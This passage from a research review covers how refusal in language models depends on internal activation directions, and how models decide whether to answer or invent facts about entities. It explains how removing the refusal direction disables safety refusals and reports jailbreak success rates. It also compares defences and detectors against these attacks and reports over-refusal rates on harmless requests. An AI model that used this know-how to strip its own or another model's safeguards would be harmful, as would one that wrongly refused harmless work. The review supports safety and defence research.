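| Over-refusal test set | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Treats the model as human | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No definite answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |

The refusal rate mostly stayed between roughly 30% and 50% in the four non-safety categories, while in Gemma it fell to 15% or less in all the others. Gemma's figures are the most reliable because the team selected the requests by Gemma's behaviour. Some of those requests may not have drawn a refusal from Llama or Qwen to begin with, so the figures for those two models do not measure a change.

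These results limit the original claim more than they contradict it. Arditi and colleagues had shown that refusing harmful requests depends on the direction, but had not tested whether a model needs it to say that a question is incomplete. The phrase "refusal is mediated by a single direction" suggests a broader finding. A test set with only harmful requests would therefore mislead a tester who wants to know whether removing the direction has made a model answer everything.

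Other results from the same study support a shared component. Joad and colleagues built one direction from a curated set of harmful and harmless prompts and tested it on a mixture of requests from all 11 categories, using only those that each model had refused. Removing the direction stopped 76% of refusals in Gemma and 87% in Qwen 7B. How well it covered different kinds of refusal depended on the model. In Gemma, removing it stopped 96% of safety and policy refusals but only 25% of the others, while in Qwen the figures were 92% and 76%.

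The directions for the individual categories did much worse. In Gemma, ten of the 11 stopped 3% of refusals or fewer when the team removed them, and the best stopped 14%. Even the one built from general harmful requests stopped only 2%. This weakens the argument from geometry, which rests on the cosine similarities between these directions. Each direction is a difference between two averages, so it captures anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, and much of that may have nothing to do with whether the model refuses. Adding any of the directions did make the models refuse more, in styles that differed by category, but refusal does not necessarily depend on a direction in normal use just because adding that direction can cause it.

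Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for parts common to different kinds of refusal. For each category, they ranked Gemma's latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 of 16,384. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. The team concludes that refusals share a core of latents, with a smaller set specific to each kind. The overlap probably overstates this core. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes their rankings more alike. An SAE also activates only a small share of its latents on any token, so a list of 1,000 could include many that hardly distinguish the two sets of prompts.

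### Families of directions

A different challenge comes from studying only refusals of harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families for directions with particular effects, instead of relying on averages. Adding more of the direction would make refusal more likely, and removing it would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

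The search found directions with fewer side effects than the difference of averages. Removing the difference-of-averages direction lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the new one lowered it to 67.9. Across seven models, the new directions reduced the drop in score by 40% on average. So part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA came from their particular direction, which seems to have included something besides refusal.

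Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. A cone with two dimensions contains every direction that can be written as

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ ≥ 0

where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and at least one of the weights is above zero. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two arrows, and (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both lie inside it. The weights cannot be negative because a negative amount of b₁ would push the model away from refusing.

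The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and removing them one at a time. As they added dimensions, the effect weakened and more of the sampled directions failed to work. The effect weakened faster in small models than in large ones, perhaps because larger models have more dimensions in which to place separate directions. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so what is called the refusal direction is at best one of many that work.

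However, perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. When the team removed one, later layers also represented the other less strongly, because each layer's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers. The team therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, in which removing either direction leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged in every layer.

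Even under this condition, they found several directions that affected refusal more than random ones did, though each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together reduced refusal more than removing any one, and removing enough of them reduced it more than removing the difference-of-averages direction. This is the best evidence that the directions are partly separate mechanisms, since removing the same mechanism twice should add nothing. They also found prompts that weakened one of the independent directions, so ordinary input can affect it.

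There are two reasons to be careful about calling these directions "mechanisms". The search optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which the team had produced with the difference-of-averages direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that sharing targets may limit how distinct the directions can be. The search can also find a direction that has the desired effect even if the model doesn't rely on it in ordinary use. The prompts that weakened one direction address this second concern only for that direction.

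### How many directions

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate what is enough to change a behaviour from what produces it. Suppose a model refuses only if two signals are both present. Removing either signal stops the refusal, so each would pass the first of Arditi and colleagues' tests. Finding one that passes therefore does not show that there are no others. If either signal alone were enough to cause a refusal, removing one would leave some refusals in place.

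Wollschläger and colleagues' results partly fit both arrangements. Removing any one of many directions reduced refusals, as in the series case, but removing several together reduced them further, which suggests some parallel routes. The non-safety refusals that Joad and colleagues studied look more like parallel routes, because they often persisted after the safety direction was removed. The evidence therefore suggests that removing one direction is often enough to switch off refusals of harmful requests, but that refusal has more than one dimension.

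A result in Arditi and colleagues' own paper also created some difficulty for the single-direction account from the start. The team ran 159 harmful requests on models with the refusal direction removed, once with each model's default system prompt (text a developer places before a conversation to guide the model) and once without it. Llama 2 7B complied with 23% of the requests when given the system prompt and 80% without it. The two larger Llama 2 models complied with 7% and 4% when given the prompt, and 61% and 63% without it. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen. The 7B model complied with 79% of requests when given the prompt and 75% without it.

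If refusals of harmful requests all depended on one direction, removing it should have worked just as well with a system prompt in place, but for Llama 2 it did not. Part of the reason seems to be that Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. The team's further analysis suggests that the two families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

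Llama 2's system prompt may produce refusals by a route that the refusal direction misses. The existence of several independent refusal directions makes this plausible, but Wollschläger and colleagues worked with other model families and did not test it. A direct test would look for further refusal directions in Llama 2 with its system prompt present, then use them to predict how many requests it will refuse after the first direction is removed. A behavioural comparison of the same requests with and without a system prompt exposed this gap in the internal explanation.

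## Defences and detectors based on the refusal direction

Attackers have used the refusal direction, and defenders have tried to use it too. Defenders have trained models to refuse without it, steered models towards refusal, and built detectors that use the activations to judge whether a request is harmful. In several cases, researchers have run the same tests on these methods and on defences that do not use the refusal direction.

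### Training a model to refuse without the signal

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. The search takes most of the computing time. R2D2, one such method, looks for new jailbreak prompts throughout training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) counted 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) for R2D2, compared with one for ordinary refusal training.

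Yu's team proposed to skip the search and remove the refusal direction instead. This makes sense only if jailbreaks act on that direction, which Arditi and colleagues had shown for just one piece of text on one small model. Yu's team applied four types of jailbreak to harmful requests in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. All four moved the activations away from refusal, and the shift aligned with the refusal direction far better than with a random one. When the team reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

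ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because fine-tuning keeps changing the activations. It removes the direction from the activations for a random share of the harmful requests while training the model to refuse them. For harmless requests, it leaves the activations alone and trains the model to give helpful answers. After training, the model runs normally. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes, compared with 2,566 for R2D2.

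On Llama 3 8B, the four jailbreaks succeeded 16.6% of the time on average before any extra training and 7.8% after ReFAT. Refusal training on the same data without ablation left the rate at 16.5%, so the gain came from removing the direction. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches for harmful changes to the input embeddings, came close at 9.2%, as did latent adversarial training (LAT), which searches for them in the activations, at 9.0%. Neither method uses an account of how refusal works. ReFAT's lead over CAT was larger on Mistral (18.4% against 27.0%).

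The methods differed most when the testers removed the refusal direction themselves. This attack succeeded 10.4% of the time after ReFAT and at least 36.5% of the time after the other methods. But ReFAT trains the model with this direction removed, and someone using a chat window cannot remove it.

The side effects were small. Llama 3 answered 97.6% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests in XSTest, about the same as before. Mistral's figure fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but it fell by the same amount after ordinary refusal training. Some jailbreaks still worked, often by pushing the model into another language or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, and suggest using more varied ones.

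### Refusals that hold beyond the first words

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) cites an earlier behavioural explanation for weak refusals from Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If an attacker supplies a compliant opening, the model tends to keep complying. Qi's team addressed this with recovery examples, in which an answer starts to comply and then turns into a refusal. Developers can add these to the training data without looking at activations.

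Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced DeepRefusal, which combines recovery examples with ablation of the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. They also tested each half separately on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the success rate of each attack in per cent.

| Training | Attacker supplies the opening words | Optimised jailbreak text | Refusal direction removed |
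|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.8 | 24.0 | 92.5 |
| Recovery examples only | 3.0 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| Ablation only | 83.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Ablation and recovery examples each protected against the attack they imitated and did almost nothing against the other. Against optimised text, either one alone did worse than no extra training, although that result comes from only 100 requests. Ablation therefore added protection that recovery examples lacked, but adding it raised the refusal rate on harmless test prompts from 20.0% to 28.5%. Removing the direction every time instead of half the time raised the rate to 49.5%. The protection did not always carry over to other models. In Mistral 7B, an attack that hides requests in computer code still succeeded 73.5% of the time after training, compared with 86.5% before.

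Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Ablation succeeded against their version 75.8% of the time, and they describe the recomputed directions as unstable. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. The strong results reported for ReFAT therefore come mainly from its own developers' tests.

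Coalson and Hong drew a different lesson from the work on multiple refusal directions. If removing one direction stops refusals, the others provide no backup, and training should create some backup. They find a refusal direction, remove it, and fine-tune the model until it refuses without that direction. Then they find the next direction, remove both, and fine-tune again, continuing for ten rounds. They compared this defence with four others on five models and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives averages over the five models. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

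| Defence | Successful jailbreaks (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 28.4 | 92 | 6.6 |
| Recovery examples | 11.1 | 59 | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 46 | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 60 | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 61 | 5.9 |
| Repeated ablation | 1.6 | 80 | 6.3 |

The recovery examples look worse than they should because of one model, Gemma 2 9B. They hardly helped it, and jailbreaks still succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with an average of 4.0% on the other four models. The difference in jailbreak success between repeated ablation and LAT is too small to be statistically reliable, but models trained with repeated ablation still answer more harmless requests.

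Part of that advantage may come from the training data. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 XSTest prompts, different from the 50 in the test, and on each model's own responses. When they used ready-made responses for Gemma 2 2B instead, it answered fewer harmless requests and jailbreaks succeeded more often.

A second experiment ties the result more closely to the internal explanation. When the team removed all ten directions from the finished Llama 3 8B model, harmful requests succeeded only 1% of the time. They then trained a version in which each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could still rely on earlier ones. With all ten directions removed from that version, harmful requests succeeded 97% of the time. The method therefore does seem to create the backup it was meant to, and the researchers used the internal explanation to work out how to build it. In the trained model,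 though, the last five directions were barely active on any prompt, so the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in a way that directions do not capture.

Changing only the wording of refusals in the training data can also make refusal depend less on one direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares models trained on refusals with eight different openings to models trained on refusals with sixteen, and measures the dependence by removing the direction. The largest drop in refusal rate at any stage of training was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen.

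Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that defences like ReFAT and DeepRefusal protect against one estimate of the direction, and that an attacker can make a new estimate from other prompts or layers. Their alternative tries to remove the difference from which anyone would estimate it. They measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the direction with

d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

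where m₁ and m₀ are the average components for harmful and harmless requests, and v₁ and v₀ are the variances. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 2, then d = 16/4 = 4. If training brings the averages to 4 and 3, d falls to 0.25, and the direction carries little information about which requests are harmful. Extra training terms keep the model refusing what it refused before. INSEP came first in the team's own benchmark of seven defences on eight models.

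Brugere and colleagues also object that most studies report a single harm score, which counts evasive or incoherent answers as safe. A defence can therefore look strong because it has damaged the model. The falling MT-Bench scores in Coalson and Hong's comparison support this concern.

### Steering towards refusal

A cheaper idea is to leave the weights alone and steer the model towards refusal. The trouble is that steering adds the same amount to every request. Suppose a model refuses when the component along the direction reaches 4, and consider four requests:

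- An ordinary harmless request scores 1.
- A disguised harmful request scores 2.
- A harmless request that sounds dangerous scores 3.
- An openly harmful request scores 5.

Without steering, the model refuses only the last of the four requests. Steering with a strength of 2 raises the scores to 3, 4, 5 and 7. The model now refuses the disguised harmful request, but also the harmless one that sounds dangerous. Steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so it cannot help the model tell these two requests apart.

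Joad and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They tested each of their 11 steering directions on 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, the same as that of a model that refuses everything. Steered Gemma 2 9B scored between 49.0% and 51.5% with every direction, but it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

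These results come from strong steering, where any effective direction would push a model towards refusing everything, so on their own they are weak evidence of differences between directions. But refusal and over-refusal also rose together at weaker settings. Directions built from SAE latents did slightly better at best. One brought Gemma to 56%, with 96% of harmful and 84% of harmless requests refused. Joad and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering is not suitable as a principled safety mechanism.

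Steering the model only on harmful requests would avoid the problem. Yu's team did this when it reset the refusal signal on jailbreak prompts, but it already knew that those prompts were harmful. In ordinary use, a detector would have to identify the harmful requests first.

### Reading harmfulness separately from refusal

A successful jailbreak often weakens the refusal direction, so it is not an obvious choice for a detector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a signal that remains during a jailbreak. Chat software adds a few markers after the user's message to show that it has ended. They compared activations at the last token of the message with those at the last marker in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

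The most informative cases were harmful requests that a model had mistakenly answered. Their activations resembled those of refused harmful requests at the last token of the message, but those of answered harmless requests at the last marker. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the message's last token and mainly refusal at the last marker.

Steering along either the refusal direction or a harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the message, could make a model refuse an ordinary request. To test whether the two directions also change the model's judgement of a request, the researchers asked it whether harmless requests could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

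Zhao's team found that some prompts that used persuasion made harmful requests look harmless to the model, but many other jailbreaks weakened refusal and left the harmfulness signal in place. This complicates the reasoning behind ReFAT, since Yu and colleagues had suggested that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless.

They used that signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It gives each request a score

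s = average over layers of [cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)]

where h is the activation at the end of the message, and m₁ and m₀ are the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. A positive score means that the request is closer to the harmful examples. No second model has to run, since the chat model computes these activations anyway.

The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The test used requests that the chat models had handled wrongly, sorted into five types for each of the three models. Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in three, with one tie. Its largest gains were on jailbreaks that use persuasion. On Llama 3 it caught 65.0% of these, while Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8%. On Qwen2 it caught only 53.5% of the jailbreaks built from templates, while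 Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

Latent Guard would also reduce, but not eliminate, over-refusal. It correctly identified 78.5% of the harmless requests that Llama 3 had wrongly refused, compared with 50.0% for Llama Guard 3. Because the test included only cases the models had got wrong, these figures do not measure how often Latent Guard would flag harmless requests in normal use.

The signal also persisted after fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of compliance. The models then answered harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. However, Ifebi and colleagues found that the performance of harmfulness probes fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

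The explanation helped here, because the team used the idea that harmfulness and refusal are separate to choose which token to read. But the comparison with Llama Guard 3 doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because it did not include a plain probe on the same activations.

Defences can also interfere with one another. INSEP trains a model so that activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. Any detector that relies on that direction at that token would then fail. Latent Guard uses activations from an earlier token, so it might still work, but its developers did not test it on models trained with INSEP.

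### Probes in deployed models

Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The team trained its probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless. The method requires access to activations but does not use the refusal direction or any other account of how the model decides to refuse, although Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the refusal direction.

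The behavioural alternative is a second language model that reads each request and decides whether it is an attack. This works well, but a classifier about as capable as the main model could double the cost of running the system. The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a classification prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The error measure gives most weight to false alarms, because requests from people defending computer systems look a lot like those from attackers.

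The probe can also be combined with the behavioural classifier, a language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and passes uncertain cases to the language model. With about 8% of requests passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in that result was large. The behavioural classifier thus remains useful, and the probe makes it practical to run by handling most requests itself.

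The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose ten tokens in a prompt point to an attack and score 5 each, while all the others score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is (50 − 10)/20 = 2, so the probe detects the attack. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (50 − 9,990)/10,000, or about −0.99, so the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues did better by replacing the average with the highest score, which would be 5 for both prompts. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but would have required more than ten times the resources.

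The team reports that its techniques, including the probes, did not significantly lower the success rate of attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works. It cites work arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

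## How models recognise entities, and why they invent facts about unknown ones

Chat models decline some requests because they are harmful and others because the model lacks the answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) calls the second case "knowledge abstention", which includes expressing uncertainty, claiming to be unable to answer and rejecting a question's premise. Black-box tests had shown that models invent more facts about obscure subjects, but had not shown why a model that can decline a question sometimes answers it anyway.

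Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, proposed that entity recognition partly explains why models invent facts about unknown entities. As a model processes a name, its activations indicate whether it can recall facts about the entity, and this signal affects whether the model answers.

### Latents for known and unknown names

The team took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They prompted two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, to supply those facts. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect, because a model can give the right genre by chance for a film it has no information about, or have information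 about a city but get the few requested facts wrong.

They next looked at the activations at the last token of each name, using a public set of SAEs that covers every layer of both models. For each latent, they calculated a separation score

s = f₁ − f₀

where f₁ is the share of known entities on which the latent is active and f₀ is the share of unknown entities. For latents that respond to unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones, but on 60% of known songs and 20% of unknown ones. It scores 0.85 for players and 0.40 for songs. The team ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types, here 0.40, so a latent that worked only for basketball players would not rank highly. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

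The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film title "12 Angry Men". The top unknown-entity latent was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

Famous names are easier to predict from one token to the next, so the latents might only be tracking how predictable the text is. On a large sample of web text, the team found almost no correlation between how strongly the latents activated and the probability the model had given each token, with a maximum of 0.067 in any model. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because a latent that is inactive on more than 97% of tokens is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything that varies across all of them. Tokens that activated the unknown-entity latents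 did tend to be somewhat less predictable.

### Making a model decline or invent

The SAEs came from the base model, before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues used the same latents to steer the chat version as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Gemma 2 2B declined some of these without steering. Adding the unknown-entity latent made it decline almost all of them, and adding the known-entity latent made it decline slightly fewer than it did without steering. As a control, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They also permanently ablated the unknown-entity direction by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along it, and the model then declined far less often.

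Individual answers show the same effect. The chat model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but adding the known-entity latent made it invent an answer. Adding the unknown-entity latent made it decline to answer a question about a famous player.

The steering was very strong, at around twice the usual length of an activation in those layers. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not recognise. At a strength of 200 it answered that it had no access to such information, but at 900 it generated text about a footballer called Leo Barnhart. The altered weights are therefore better evidence than the steering that the model relies on the direction.

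The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the team repeated the study with a different set of SAEs. In Llama, adding the unknown-entity latent made the model decline to answer more often and removing it made the model decline less often, but adding the known-entity latent did not make it decline less often.

Base models are not trained to decline questions they can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that models learn the recognition signal in pre-training, because it helps them predict text, and that chat training then connects the signal to declining such questions.

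### Attention heads that fetch facts

Recognition also affects how a model retrieves facts. Earlier research had found that a model's first layers combine the tokens of a name into a representation at the name's last token. Attention heads in later layers then copy relevant facts from there to the final token of the prompt, where the answer begins. To find these heads in Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues copied selected activations from prompts about known entities into runs about unknown ones, and measured how far each copy moved the output towards the answer for the known entity. Two important heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard.

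These heads give more weight to the name when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced that weight even for known entities, and adding the known-entity latent increased it for unknown ones. The signal therefore seems to influence how much information about the entity reaches the answer, as well as encouraging the model to decline.

The evidence for this second effect varies by model. The team compared each latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than the random latent in all ten comparisons in both Gemma models and in seven in Llama. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more in nine comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity latent in that model did so in nine, but this result is less convincing because the team's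 procedure had selected the first-ranked one.

### Declining by default

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a fuller pathway in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used circuit tracing, which involved training a more readable stand-in for part of the network, made of 30 million features that play much the same role as an SAE's latents. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the first word of the answer. They then tested the map by changing the features in the real model.

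They start by observing that pre-training teaches models to invent facts. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. The name gave no clue to the sport, but a sentence like that usually ends with one. In a chat, the same model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The map shows how the chat version reaches that reply:

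1. Words about sport activate features that push the model to name one.
2. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push it to apologise.
3. The name activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
4. No feature for a known entity is active to oppose them, so the apology wins.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, the first two steps are the same. The name then activates features specific to Jordan, which activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball". In a chat, the model therefore declines by default unless it recognises the entity.

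To illustrate the competition with invented numbers, suppose the push to answer is always 3, the chat format contributes 4 to the push to decline, and an unfamiliar name adds 2. For Batkin, the push to decline is 4 + 2 = 6, which exceeds 3, so the model declines. For Jordan, recognition subtracts 4 and leaves 0, so the model answers. A moderately familiar name might subtract 2, leaving 4 − 2 = 2, and the model would still answer. In this example, whether the model can recall the particular fact doesn't affect whether it answers.

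Lindsey and colleagues think this explains an error they found. They asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features they had found with the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline to name a paper.

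Other interventions had mixed results. Boosting the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural levels. The team concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism. It says its maps satisfactorily explain about a quarter of the prompts it tries. It presents its examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are common.

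Both studies found that recognition influences whether a model declines to answer, but the most effective intervention differed. In Gemma, adding the unknown-entity signal had a large effect and adding the known-entity signal a small one. In Claude, the known-answer features could produce an invented answer, while the unfamiliar-name features could not produce a refusal about Jordan. Circuit tracing, the method used on Claude, takes attention patterns as given, so its maps could not show an effect like the one Ferrando and colleagues found on the attention heads that fetch facts.

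### Recognition in other models

A model can have the recognition signal and still not use it to decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish chat models with between 1.5 billion and 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group. In every model, a linear probe on activations from before the model began its answer distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly. Probes trained on one type of entity also worked well on the others, which supports Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the signal is general.

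However, only two of the models' 2,520 answers about athletes were refusals and one was hedged, although 1,680 of the answers concerned obscure or invented people. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. Even so, the result fits the idea that pre-training creates the signal and later training has to connect it to refusing to answer.

In the same models, recognising a person did not guarantee accurate answers about them. The recognition signal was already close to perfect in the smallest model, but that model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes under a strict standard and six under a more lenient one. The largest model did so for 19 and 33, respectively. The small models often identified a person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

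Steering has also worked in Polish. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing the activations against a familiarity direction made a model decline 97.6% of the time on known entities. Pushing the other way reduced the refusal rate on unfamiliar entities to about 2%. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and turned much of the output into gibberish, so a large disturbance alone does not make the model decline. Pushing towards refusal along a separate direction in a late layer had no effect on questions about well-known entities.

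*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the directions that best detected questions about non-existent entities were almost perpendicular to those that changed the answers. Their cosine similarities were 0.12 to 0.20, so removing one direction would leave at least 98% of the other's length. Most experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, so the exact figures may change.

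Ferrando and colleagues chose latents for detection and still steered with them successfully, possibly because they steered strongly. If a latent's cosine similarity with the effective direction is 0.2, steering by twice the length of an activation moves the activation 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of that length along the effective direction. That could be enough to change the answer even if the latent is mainly a detector. Strong steering would not easily explain why removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights also had a large effect.

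### Errors that recognition does not explain

Even when a name is certain to be unfamiliar, whether a model invents an answer depends partly on what the question asks. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models about made-up subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. They counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

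They suspected that models invent more when a simple formula can produce an answer. For each relation they fitted a formula

ô = Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject, ô is the predicted activation for the answer, and W and b are learned from real examples. A formula that works well on real subjects will also give a plausible result for an invented one. The formula fitted better for constellations than for chief executives, and when asked about the invented star Bolo-03459, a model placed it in Scorpius.

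Across the relations, the fit of the formula correlated with the rate of invented answers at between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model. The relationship remained after the team controlled for how much the made-up names sounded like real entities. However, it is only a correlation, and some relations have fewer plausible answers than others. Jung and Gonen's test with invented terms showed that the wording of a question matters too.

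Another gap concerns false statements about well-known entities. A model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may use the link to say correctly that he worked there, or wrongly that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call the false claim an associated hallucination. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B more than 12,000 factual questions, and blocked attention to the subject's name to see how much each wrong answer depended on it. They classed an error as associated if blocking changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer.

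Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. The subject's activation was about as strong, and a similar amount of information flowed from the name to the final token. The researchers had sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention to the name, which partly explains the similar information flow but not the similar activation strength. Probes separated correct answers from unassociated errors well, but were much worse at separating correct answers from associated errors.

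In an associated error, the model has recognised the entity, in Ferrando and colleagues' terms, and the heads that fetch facts are working, but they retrieve the wrong fact. A recognition signal therefore cannot flag this kind of error. For the most popular subjects in Llama, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors thus made up about three in ten errors for these subjects, compared with about one in a hundred for the least popular.

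Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a separate sign of error. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, they excluded questions the model declined to answer and searched for latents that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire. It scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, which makes it useful but much less reliable than the recognition signal is for telling famous names from invented ones.

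*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes confabulations, where the model never properly learned the fact, from semantic illusions, where it knows the fact but gives a wrong answer. Methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes another cause of reasoning errors: learned links between a person and, say, an institution or award can override the clue in the prompt that should decide the answer. It describes questions in which models had to use such clues to choose between scientists. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, whereas they should have made more if familiarity were misleading them. In one Claude setting, the error rate fell from 34% to 17%.

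This account also mostly doesn't cover long answers. Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues studied short answers about an entity named in the prompt. In a biography, the model introduces new names and dates itself, and each sentence can be wrong even if the model started writing because it recognised the person. Min and colleagues found unsupported statements even in biographies of the best-known people.

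### Predictions on new cases

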